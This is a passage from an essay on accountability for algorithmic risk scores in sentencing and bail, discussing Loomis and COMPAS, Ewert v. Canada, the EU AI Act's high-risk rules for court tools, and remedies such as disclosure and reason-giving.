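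The judge therefore cannot answer for whatever the choices built into the tool added to the sentence, but the people who made those choices might. Kentucky's legislators put their generous cut-off for bail into a public law, and voters could hold it against them. Accountability is missing only if the people who made the choices cannot be held to account either, and if their choices affected the decision. Some Pennsylvania judges never noticed the box on their form, so they had no influence from it to explain.

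A judge who signs a sentence remains responsible for it in the sense of taking the criticism and risking reversal on appeal, but may be unable to explain the part that came from a risk tool's score. Judges also rely on experts whose methods they don't fully understand, such as psychiatrists, and few people object. But a lawyer can usually question the psychiatrist, and may have no way to question whoever chose the weights in the tool.

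Sentencing guidelines also contain choices made by someone other than the sentencing judge. The US Sentencing Commission drew the federal grid, so anyone who objects to all such choices would have to object to the guidelines and to most statutes. But a defence lawyer can read the grid, check which box applies and, since *Kimbrough*, argue that the Commission's policy is wrong. The comparison with guidelines is therefore a good defence of predictive tools only when their workings are public.

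Supporters of predictive tools add that a published formula is easier to examine than a judge's intuition. Manchanda and colleagues make this case only for formulas that disclose their factors and weights. They would avoid "black boxes" in criminal justice because these raise serious constitutional concerns and have not proved more accurate. They also want a human available to correct mistakes, since errors in criminal justice data are common.

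Publishing a formula lets judges and lawyers learn how a tool works, but only if they read it. Virginia's judges can look up their worksheet, yet most of those surveyed were not very familiar with the tool.

### One sentence and the people behind it

The best-known American ruling on a secret risk score at sentencing is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors had charged Loomis with five offences connected to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The corrections department then prepared a presentence report for the judge, with a COMPAS assessment attached. The assessment rated Loomis high-risk on all three of its scales, for pretrial, general and violent reoffending.

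The presentence report included a warning that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone went to prison or for how long. The prosecutor still urged the judge to use them in choosing the sentence. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk assessment. Loomis received six years in prison followed by five under supervision, within a maximum of 17 and a half years.

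Several people and institutions contributed to that result, and each could explain a different part of it.

| Who | Part in the sentence | Could explain | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northpointe, the designer | Chose the facts and weights in COMPAS | How the facts produced the score | The weights, which it kept as a trade secret |
| Department of Corrections | Chose COMPAS for statewide use in 2012 | Why it chose this tool | How accurate the scores were in Wisconsin |
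| Report writer | Gathered the facts and attached the score | Where the facts came from | Why they added up to "high risk" |
| Trial judge | Chose the sentence | Why the crime and record called for prison | Why the score was high |
| State supreme court | Reviewed the sentence | Whether the judge's reasons were lawful | Whether the score was accurate |

Only Northpointe knew how COMPAS had produced the score, but when the company asked to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, the court refused without giving a reason. At the hearing, the justices repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The two sides disagreed about how it used gender. Loomis believed it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it compared each offender with others of the same gender. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court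 "needed all the help it could get" and called it a mistake to refuse the company's brief.

The gap in accountability can be smaller where a sentencing commission designs the tool and invites objections, as Pennsylvania's did. The public could question the commission in advance, although a defendant still could not question it at a sentencing hearing.

### What the Wisconsin court allowed

Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process because he could not check the accuracy of a secret method, the score described a group instead of him as an individual, and it took gender into account. In July 2016 the court rejected all three arguments. It noted that Loomis and the judge had seen the same assessment, and that he could check the 21 questions and answers listed in it, such as how many times police had arrested him. It also reasoned that judges could weigh the score against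 other facts about the individual. Finally, it held that including gender made the tool more accurate and that Loomis had not shown the judge relied on gender.

The answer about secrecy is the least convincing. Suppose a defendant finds that two of the 12 arrests in an assessment belong to someone else. The defendant can have the number corrected, but cannot tell whether the score should fall from 8 to 6 or stay the same. The defence also cannot argue that the tool gives arrests too much weight without knowing what the weight is. By contrast, a lawyer could recalculate a Public Safety Assessment score by hand.

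The court restricted how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and they may not treat it as the determining factor in whether an offender can safely live in the community under supervision. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. But they may use the score to divert low-risk offenders from prison or to set the terms of supervision.

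Those rules are hard to apply together. If a judge diverts one burglar because of a low score and imprisons an otherwise identical burglar because of a high score, the score has determined who goes to prison. Virginia's diversion box created the same difficulty, since judges seem to have treated an empty box as a reason to sentence more harshly.

The requirement for independent reasons also cannot show whether the score changed the sentence. Suppose a judge plans to impose five years, sees a high score and imposes six. A serious crime and a long record would probably justify either sentence, so the judge can give proper reasons for six years without mentioning the extra year. The judge who sentenced Loomis later said that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, and the court accepted this. That may well be true, but the judge never had to sentence Loomis without the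 score. People do not always know what influenced them, as the Dane County commissioner's account of the violence flag suggests.

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack, who also agreed with the result, tried to clarify the limit by writing that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. The distinction helps a judge who knows how much the score mattered, but it does little to prevent anchoring, which can affect judges who believe they gave a number no weight.

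### Warnings that do not help judges check the score

The court also required every presentence report with a COMPAS assessment to include five warnings:

- The company has kept secret how it weighs the facts and calculates the scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk.
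- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a study of its accuracy in Wisconsin.
- Its designers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The court expected officials to update the warnings as research progressed. It acknowledged that it could not judge the scientific reliability of the studies it cited, so it was asking trial judges to allow for weaknesses it could not measure.

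*State v. Loomis*, a 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that the warnings were unlikely to work because they do not name the studies or explain how strong the criticisms are, and because judges lack the information to evaluate the tool. Judges also face pressure to use risk tools, because official bodies endorse them and people find it hard to disregard a number that looks scientific. The comment recommends excluding tools with secret methods, or restricting their use until more research is available.

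The point about missing information is persuasive. A judge who reads that studies have "raised questions" about race cannot tell whether to treat a Black defendant's score of 8 as an 8, a 7 or a 4. The prediction that judges will find the score hard to resist is less certain. Judges in Dane County and Virginia often overrode their tools, and most of the judges interviewed in Pennsylvania had never looked at theirs. None of that evidence concerns COMPAS, though, and even a tool with a small average influence can affect some people's sentences.

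Courts might lose little accuracy by excluding secret tools. In *Loomis*, Abrahamson cited a study in which a model using only four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) performed as well as COMPAS. If that result holds elsewhere, courts could use a formula that every lawyer can read. Other studies she cited reached different conclusions about COMPAS's accuracy, so a court would still need to test any replacement on its own defendants.

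Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) treats this kind of secrecy as part of a wider conflict between intellectual property and civil rights. Katyal doubted that American legislators would act soon, and proposed that companies adopt codes of conduct and assess their products' effects on people, and that the law protect whistleblowers. An employee who revealed a serious flaw could help thousands of defendants at once, but a defendant at a sentencing hearing needs an explanation that day.

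### Canada made the agency answer for its tools

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada considered whether a public agency had properly checked its tools. The case concerned prison decisions, not sentencing. Jeffrey Ewert is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, and had spent more than 30 years in federal custody. The prison service used five psychological and statistical tools to assess inmates' psychopathy and risk of reoffending. Their developers had built and tested them mainly on non-Indigenous people, and Ewert argued that no research had shown they were valid for Indigenous inmates.

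A Canadian statute requires the service to take "all reasonable steps" to make sure its information about offenders is accurate. Seven of the nine judges held that this duty covered the tools' results and that the service had broken it. The service had long known about the concerns but kept using the tools without checking them, although it was feasible to do so. The two dissenters thought the duty covered only facts such as age and criminal record, so the service merely had to record the scores correctly.

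Ewert's constitutional claims failed because he had no evidence that the tools overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous inmates. Getting that evidence would have required the kind of research that the service had not done. His statutory claim succeeded without proof that the tools were wrong, because the service had to show that it had made reasonable efforts to check them.

This divides the work better than *Loomis* did. Wisconsin had not finished checking COMPAS on its own population either, but the court mainly responded by warning judges about that. A prison service or corrections department can commission a study of thousands of offenders, while a judge with one defendant in court cannot.

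*Ewert* depended on a specific statute, however, so courts elsewhere cannot simply copy it. Its practical effect was also limited, because the court declared that the service had broken the law but did not overturn any decision about Ewert. According to the court's plain-language summary, *Ewert v. Canada (Correctional Service)* (2018), he would still have had to bring a separate case to challenge such a decision.

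### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on a tool's maker and on the court or agency that uses it. Its strictest rules for permitted systems cover those it classifies as high-risk. These include AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. The Act lists tools that assess the risk of reoffending separately, under law enforcement. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat criminal courts as law enforcement authorities for this purpose, as well as judicial ones. A risk score for a sentencing judge could therefore be high-risk even if it offers no legal advice.

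Courts may still use high-risk tools, but the maker must ensure that they perform accurately and must assess and reduce the risks to people's rights. Article 14 of the Act requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and disregard its output. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in certain decisions that seriously affect them. This right would help a defendant find out whether a score had affected the sentence. The explanation might not reveal the weights, since a court could explain that it used a score to assess risk without explaining how the software calculated it.

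Under the draft guidelines, a tool's classification generally depends on its purpose. The guidelines require that a human make the final decision, but a judge's approval of the result is not a sufficient safeguard to spare the tool's maker from high-risk status. They allow exemptions for narrow or preparatory tasks, but not for systems that profile people. The table shows how they would classify several court tools.

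| Tool | High-risk under the draft guidelines? |
|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment from the facts and the law | Yes |
| Finds similar cases and proposes text for the decision | Yes |
| Searches case law by keyword | Generally no |
| Assigns cases by judges' specialisation, workload or holidays | No |
| Assigns cases and also assesses whether one judge or a panel should hear them | Possibly |
| Sorts incoming claims by type | Exempt as a narrow or preparatory task |
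| Sorts claims and recommends whether to admit them | Yes |

Ordinary case allocation therefore falls outside the high-risk rules. The Commission reasons that it is an administrative activity that does not affect justice in individual cases. That reasoning is hard to accept in a court like Harris County's, where the choice of magistrate may matter more than any risk score. Poland's random draw would probably fall outside the rules too. A system that used risk scores to choose the judge might not, because the scores could be high-risk.

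The Commission's examples don't include deviation alerts. The closest is a tool that compares a judge's draft with the file and points out facts it missed. That tool can be exempt if it doesn't influence how the judge resolves those facts. An alert that a sentence is unusually short is meant to make the judge reconsider the result, so it probably would not be exempt.

The Act may also miss some tools that affect sentences. It applies only to AI systems, and a points worksheet that a clerk can add up by hand may not count as one. Such a worksheet is easy to publish, so secrecy is less of a concern, but people can still be jailed because of its cut-offs. Prosecutors' software may be another gap. The draft guidelines generally place it under the law enforcement rules, which include tools for assessing reoffending and profiling suspects but don't list sentence recommendations separately. Software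 like Shanghai's could influence a sentence through the prosecutor even if the judge never used it.

The obligations for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the original start date for court tools. In June 2026, members of the European Parliament voted by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone the obligations (European Parliament, *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the original start date.

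The new date for stand-alone systems, including those for courts, is 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to late technical standards, which are supposed to show makers how to comply. Standards bodies published the first one for high-risk systems only that month. The May 2026 guidelines on classification were a draft for consultation, so their examples could still change.

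### Three official approaches in 2026

China's top court restated in 2026 that the judge alone is responsible for a decision, whatever the software recommends. This rule makes it clear whom to blame, but it does not give the judge a way to explain why the software treated certain cases as similar, or give the defence access to systems like Shanghai's.

In March 2026, a task force of the Council on Criminal Justice, a US think tank, released a decision framework for agencies that buy and use AI. It followed the framework with three worked examples, which *Critical Case Studies* (Roberts, 2026) introduces. They cover software that drafts police reports, public defenders' use of general-purpose AI, and tools that classify prisoners. None of the examples deals with a judge's decision, and the framework has no legal force.

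The task force's approach is still relevant to judges because agencies following it would reconsider a tool whenever its user or purpose changed. Prison and probation staff used COMPAS to plan treatment before judges began using it to decide on punishment. A corrections department that reconsidered the tool at that point would have had to ask whether a score for planning treatment was suitable for choosing a sentence. Wisconsin's supreme court dealt with that question only after Loomis had been sentenced.

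The EU's rules put more duties on the maker, whom Loomis could not question. They are also the only ones of the three to set legal requirements for the tool itself. But a maker could comply with all of them while a judge misunderstood the score, so judges would still need to give reasons. Under China's approach, by contrast, judges must answer for the decision even though they may not have the information to do so.

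### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Disclosure to the defence is the most direct remedy. Loomis had his score and the answers behind it, but he also needed the tool's weights and evidence of how accurate it was for people like him. Courts can use a tool with public weights, as they do with the Public Safety Assessment. Other software remains secret even where courts have called for openness, as with Poland's case-allocation software.

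In the Dane County bail trial, lawyers on both sides had the printout whenever the commissioner did, which shows that disclosure can work in a hearing of a few minutes. The trial cannot show how much disclosure helped defendants, because it had no group in which the commissioner saw the score and the lawyers did not.

Requiring judges to give reasons for following a tool would address an imbalance in many systems. If judges must explain only their departures, agreeing with the tool takes less work and carries less risk of blame. Virginia's experience suggests that requiring explanations affects what judges do. Judges there complied with the guidelines, which they must give reasons for departing from, far more often than with the diversion recommendations, which they could ignore without explanation. Other differences between the two probably account for some of that gap.

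Neither Virginia nor Kentucky made judges explain why they had agreed with a recommendation, so their results do not test this remedy. Abrahamson proposed something close to it in *Loomis*. She would have required judges to discuss on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the defendant, which might have led some judges to discover that they did not understand the score.

Judges might paste in the same reasons every time. A useful reason would have to refer to the defendant, such as "The score is high mainly because of three missed court dates, and the defendant has missed another since." A court could reasonably require such a reason before imposing a long sentence. This would be harder in a bail court that hears 40 people in an afternoon, where extra paperwork could leave less time to listen to them.

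If judges recorded a provisional view before seeing the score, the tool's effect would be easier to identify. Suppose a judge writes down 12 months, then reads that the defendant is high-risk and imposes 15. The judge would then have to explain the extra three months. An appeal court could ask what the score added that was not already in the file, which is much easier to answer than whether the judge "considered" or "relied on" the score.

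Grgić-Hlača and colleagues used this method in a laboratory experiment with lay participants. Their experiment shows how to measure changes of mind, but not whether recording a first view would make judges less susceptible to anchoring. The recorded view could also become a new anchor, because a judge who has written down 12 months may be reluctant to change it even when the presentence report contains something important. Courts could reduce this problem by giving the judge all the facts first and holding back only the score.

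Publishing override data would let people outside the court see when judges reject a tool's recommendations. New York City's figures on how often bail decisions match the city's assessment show that courts can produce such data. But override rates for individual judges are easy to misread, because they partly measure leniency. Publishing judges' names could also narrow their discretion by pushing them to conform, especially where legislators decide on reappointment, as in Virginia.

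A court could avoid much of this by publishing totals for the whole bench, counting lenient and harsh overrides separately. Those figures would be more useful for questioning the policy's designers than for ranking judges. In the mid-Atlantic bail court, for example, judges rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain. The judges may have been too lenient or the cut-off too strict, and the officials who chose the cut-off should have to explain why they kept it.
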